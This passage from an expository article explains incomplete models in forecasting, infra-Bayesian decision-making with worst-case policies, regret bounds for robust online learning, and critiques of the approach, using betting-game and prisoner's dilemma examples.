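where K is the length of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant. If K + C is 20, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast misses the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 690. The bound holds for any process that respects the range, computable or not. With a hypothesis that copies the forecasts and shifts them slightly, Kusum also proves that the mixture passes a smoothed calibration test on every sequence.

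### Hypotheses that leave gaps

Another approach is to use hypotheses that describe only part of what will happen, called incomplete models. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, represents each one by a convex set of probability measures, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also in the set. If the hypothesis is that all the even bits are 0, the set contains every measure under which this is certain. Each strategy open to the opponent corresponds to a member of the set, even if the strategy is random or uncomputable. An incomplete model is true if the real process is one of its members, so several models can be true at once.

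Bayes' rule can't weigh these hypotheses in the usual way, because a set of measures doesn't give the data a single probability. Kosoy instead treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market. Suppose a ticket costs 80 cents and pays $1 if the next even bit is 0. A gambler who relies on the even bits being 0 can buy it and gain 20 cents for certain. Kosoy proves that there are always prices at which the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit, whatever happens next. This limits how much each gambler can ever gain. If this gambler's limit is $5, the price can be 80 cents or less in at most 25 even rounds.

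For any countable collection of incomplete models, the resulting forecasts converge with probability one to every model that is true, even if the opponent knows the forecast before choosing. The forecaster also learns to expect zeros any fixed number of rounds ahead, though this is weaker than the merging of opinions in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Kosoy gives no rate of convergence and leaves aside how much computation the prices require.

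If an expert lacks predictions only for whole rounds, an older method called sleeping experts also works for next-round forecasts. It lets the expert abstain in those rounds. Incomplete models can also leave gaps within a round, for example by predicting that the next symbol from 0 to 3 will be odd without specifying whether it will be 1 or 3.

### Choosing by the worst case

A player who can forecast the even bits well must still decide what to do about the others. Suppose that in each round a player may stake $1 on either bit at even odds, or sit out. As in the guessing game, a player who maximizes expected payoff stakes the full dollar whenever the mixture's forecast differs from one half, however slightly. Once the player has learned the zeros, it wins $50 in the even rounds of a 100-round game. An opponent who can compute the forecasts can win all of it back in the free rounds.

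In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to make decisions with incomplete models. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they wrote as Diffractor and Vanessa, proposes choosing the policy, or plan for the whole game, with the best worst-case expected payoff. In a 2022 interview on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy credits the approach to imprecise probability, a theory used mainly by decision theorists and economists.

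If H is the set of environments that the hypothesis allows, the player chooses the policy π that maximizes

min over e in H of E[payoff of π in e].

In the betting game, the best policy stakes $1 on 0 in every even round. In the free rounds, any predictable bet loses in the worst case, so the player sits out and keeps the $50. Tossing a coin for each free bet would also break even on average. Hedge gets the same protection by randomizing, but here the player applies worst-case reasoning only to the bits it can't explain.

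A player with several incomplete hypotheses gives them prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and maximizes the weighted sum of the worst cases,

Σᵢ wᵢ × (worst expected payoff under Hᵢ).

Suppose the player gives weight w to "the even bits are 0" and the rest to "anything may happen". Betting on 0 in even rounds until the first loss earns $50 under the first hypothesis and loses $1 in the worst case under the second. This policy beats sitting out if 50w exceeds 1 − w, which happens when w is above about 2%. Watching a few even rounds before betting doesn't help, because in the worst case the opponent waits for the first bet before playing a 1.

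### Updating without changing the plan

A player who updates each measure in a set by Bayes' rule and then looks for the worst case again may abandon a good plan. In an example from the 2020 introduction, the player sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". One of two payoff rules applies, but the player has no probability for either.

- **Copy** pays 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 for naming the other.
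- **Reverse** pays 0.5 after tails, whatever the player says. After heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

Always saying "tails" has an expected payoff of 0.5 under Copy and 0.75 under Reverse. Naming the side that came up has an expected payoff of 1 under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse, so always saying "tails" is better in the worst case. But after the coin lands heads, each answer has a payoff of 1 under one rule and 0 under the other, so a player who updates each measure separately sees no difference between the two answers.

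Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping a pair (m, b) for each measure. The first term, m, is the part of the measure that agrees with the observation, without rescaling its total to one, and b is the expected payoff from the branches that didn't occur. For each action, the player adds b to the expected payoff under m, takes the lowest sum across the pairs, and compares actions by that value. If the player would have said "tails" after tails, b is 0.5 under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse. After heads, the two answers compare as follows.

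| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 | 0.25 |

The player sticks to "tails", as planned. A final rescaling brings the values back to the usual range without changing their order.

### Regret against a partial hypothesis

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure how quickly a player can learn which incomplete hypotheses are true. In their setting, a hypothesis M assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round the opponent picks any distribution from the set for the player's action, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. If V(M) is the best worst-case expected payoff for one round under M, the player's regret over T rounds is the largest possible value of

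T × V(M) − E[total payoff]

over all opponents who respect M. In the betting game, we can treat each pair of rounds as one decision. Then V(M) is $1 for the zeros, and a player with sublinear regret earns on average at least close to $1 per pair. If several hypotheses are true, low regret against all of them gives the player about the highest of their guaranteed payoffs, or more.

Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for two kinds of problem. One is a linear version of the choice among uncertain actions. The other consists of repeated episodes with a finite number of states, where the bound is of order

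H√(S³AT)

for T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). They compare the player with the worst-case value because a player who tries to match the best policy in hindsight may have regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

The player relies on market prices, as in Kosoy's earlier method, because an opponent could keep a forecast based on average past outcomes too optimistic forever. It picks actions that either earn well or help to tell the hypotheses apart. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and the general upper and lower bounds don't match. The results also don't help with irreversible choices, because the same actions, with the same sets of distributions, are available in every decision.

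### When the opponent is kinder than the worst case

Critics object that these guarantees permit foolish behaviour when things go well. Suppose the player now also receives a $3 gift whenever a free bit is 1. A sensible player bets on 0 in every even round. A foolish player does the same except after a gift, when they bet on 1 and are certain to lose a dollar.

| | Sensible player | Foolish player |
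|---|---|---|
| Pair without a gift | $1 | $1 |
| Pair with a gift | $4 | $2 |

Both policies guarantee $1 per pair, so the foolish one has no regret against the hypothesis that the even bits are 0. If the opponent always gives the gift, the foolish player earns $200 over 100 pairs instead of $400. The update rule doesn't correct this because in the worst case the gift never comes, so the player's choices after a gift don't affect the guaranteed minimum. An ordinary mixture that had learned the zeros would bet on 0.

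A richer class can rule out the foolish policy. If the player also considers the hypothesis that at least nine in ten free bits are 1, the sensible policy guarantees an average of $3.70 per pair. The foolish policy never earns more than $2 per pair, so its regret is linear. The critics therefore accept that partial hypotheses improve on the guarantees of classical learning theory, which can fail completely outside the class. They object that the class must account for most of the player's good luck, and nobody has shown how rich it must be to do so.

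A general hypothesis such as "unexplained events cost me at most $1 per round on average" doesn't solve the problem, because it has to specify the period it averages over. Ever longer runs of good and bad luck would refute it for any fixed period. If the period is the player's whole lifetime, testing the hypothesis may take much of that lifetime.

Defenders answer that acts that look foolish can be useful exploration, since a player has to try an action to rule out hidden benefits. They add that a natural algorithm, which picks a plausible hypothesis and follows its best policy, would bet on 1 after a gift only if doing so were part of the best policy under some plausible hypothesis. The critics reply that exploration doesn't explain why a player should repeat an action after seeing it fail many times.

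The second defence seems stronger, but it relies on the algorithm behaving sensibly, which the regret bound doesn't require. One proposed repair is to require policies that remain best when the environment contains a little noise. If every free bit had at least a 1% chance of being a gift, the sensible policy would guarantee $1.03 per pair and the foolish one $1.01. This breaks the tie here, but the defenders haven't shown that the requirement can be met in general. When two hypotheses are both true, there may be no policy that is best for both.

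### Does this avoid the grain of truth problem?

The 2020 introduction presents infra-Bayesianism as a solution to the grain of truth problem. A partial hypothesis only has to be true of the opponent's strategy, so it can be much simpler than the strategy. A player can even include the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is true of every opponent.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each of two patient players gives all its weight to the hypothesis "the other player cooperates as long as I have always cooperated". A player who defected would gain 1/4 once and might then lose 1/2 in every later round, so both cooperate forever and both hypotheses are true. Neither player has to predict what the other would do after a defection, or know how the other reasons. In this example, partial hypotheses avoid the circularity that made a grain of truth hard to construct.

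If each player's only hypothesis is instead that anything may happen, both defect forever. Their hypotheses are also true, and neither player has any regret against them, but each earns 1/4 per round instead of 3/4. Including a true hypothesis is therefore easy, but someone still has to find a useful one. Low regret here guarantees each player a minimum payoff, but not the accurate forecasts or approximate equilibrium of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

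Kusum's result weakens the case for a new kind of hypothesis if the goal is only to forecast, because an ordinary mixture over programs with a reflective oracle already learns every computable partial rule. But no program can compute that mixture exactly, and a player who acts on the mixture's forecasts can still lose every free round of the betting game.
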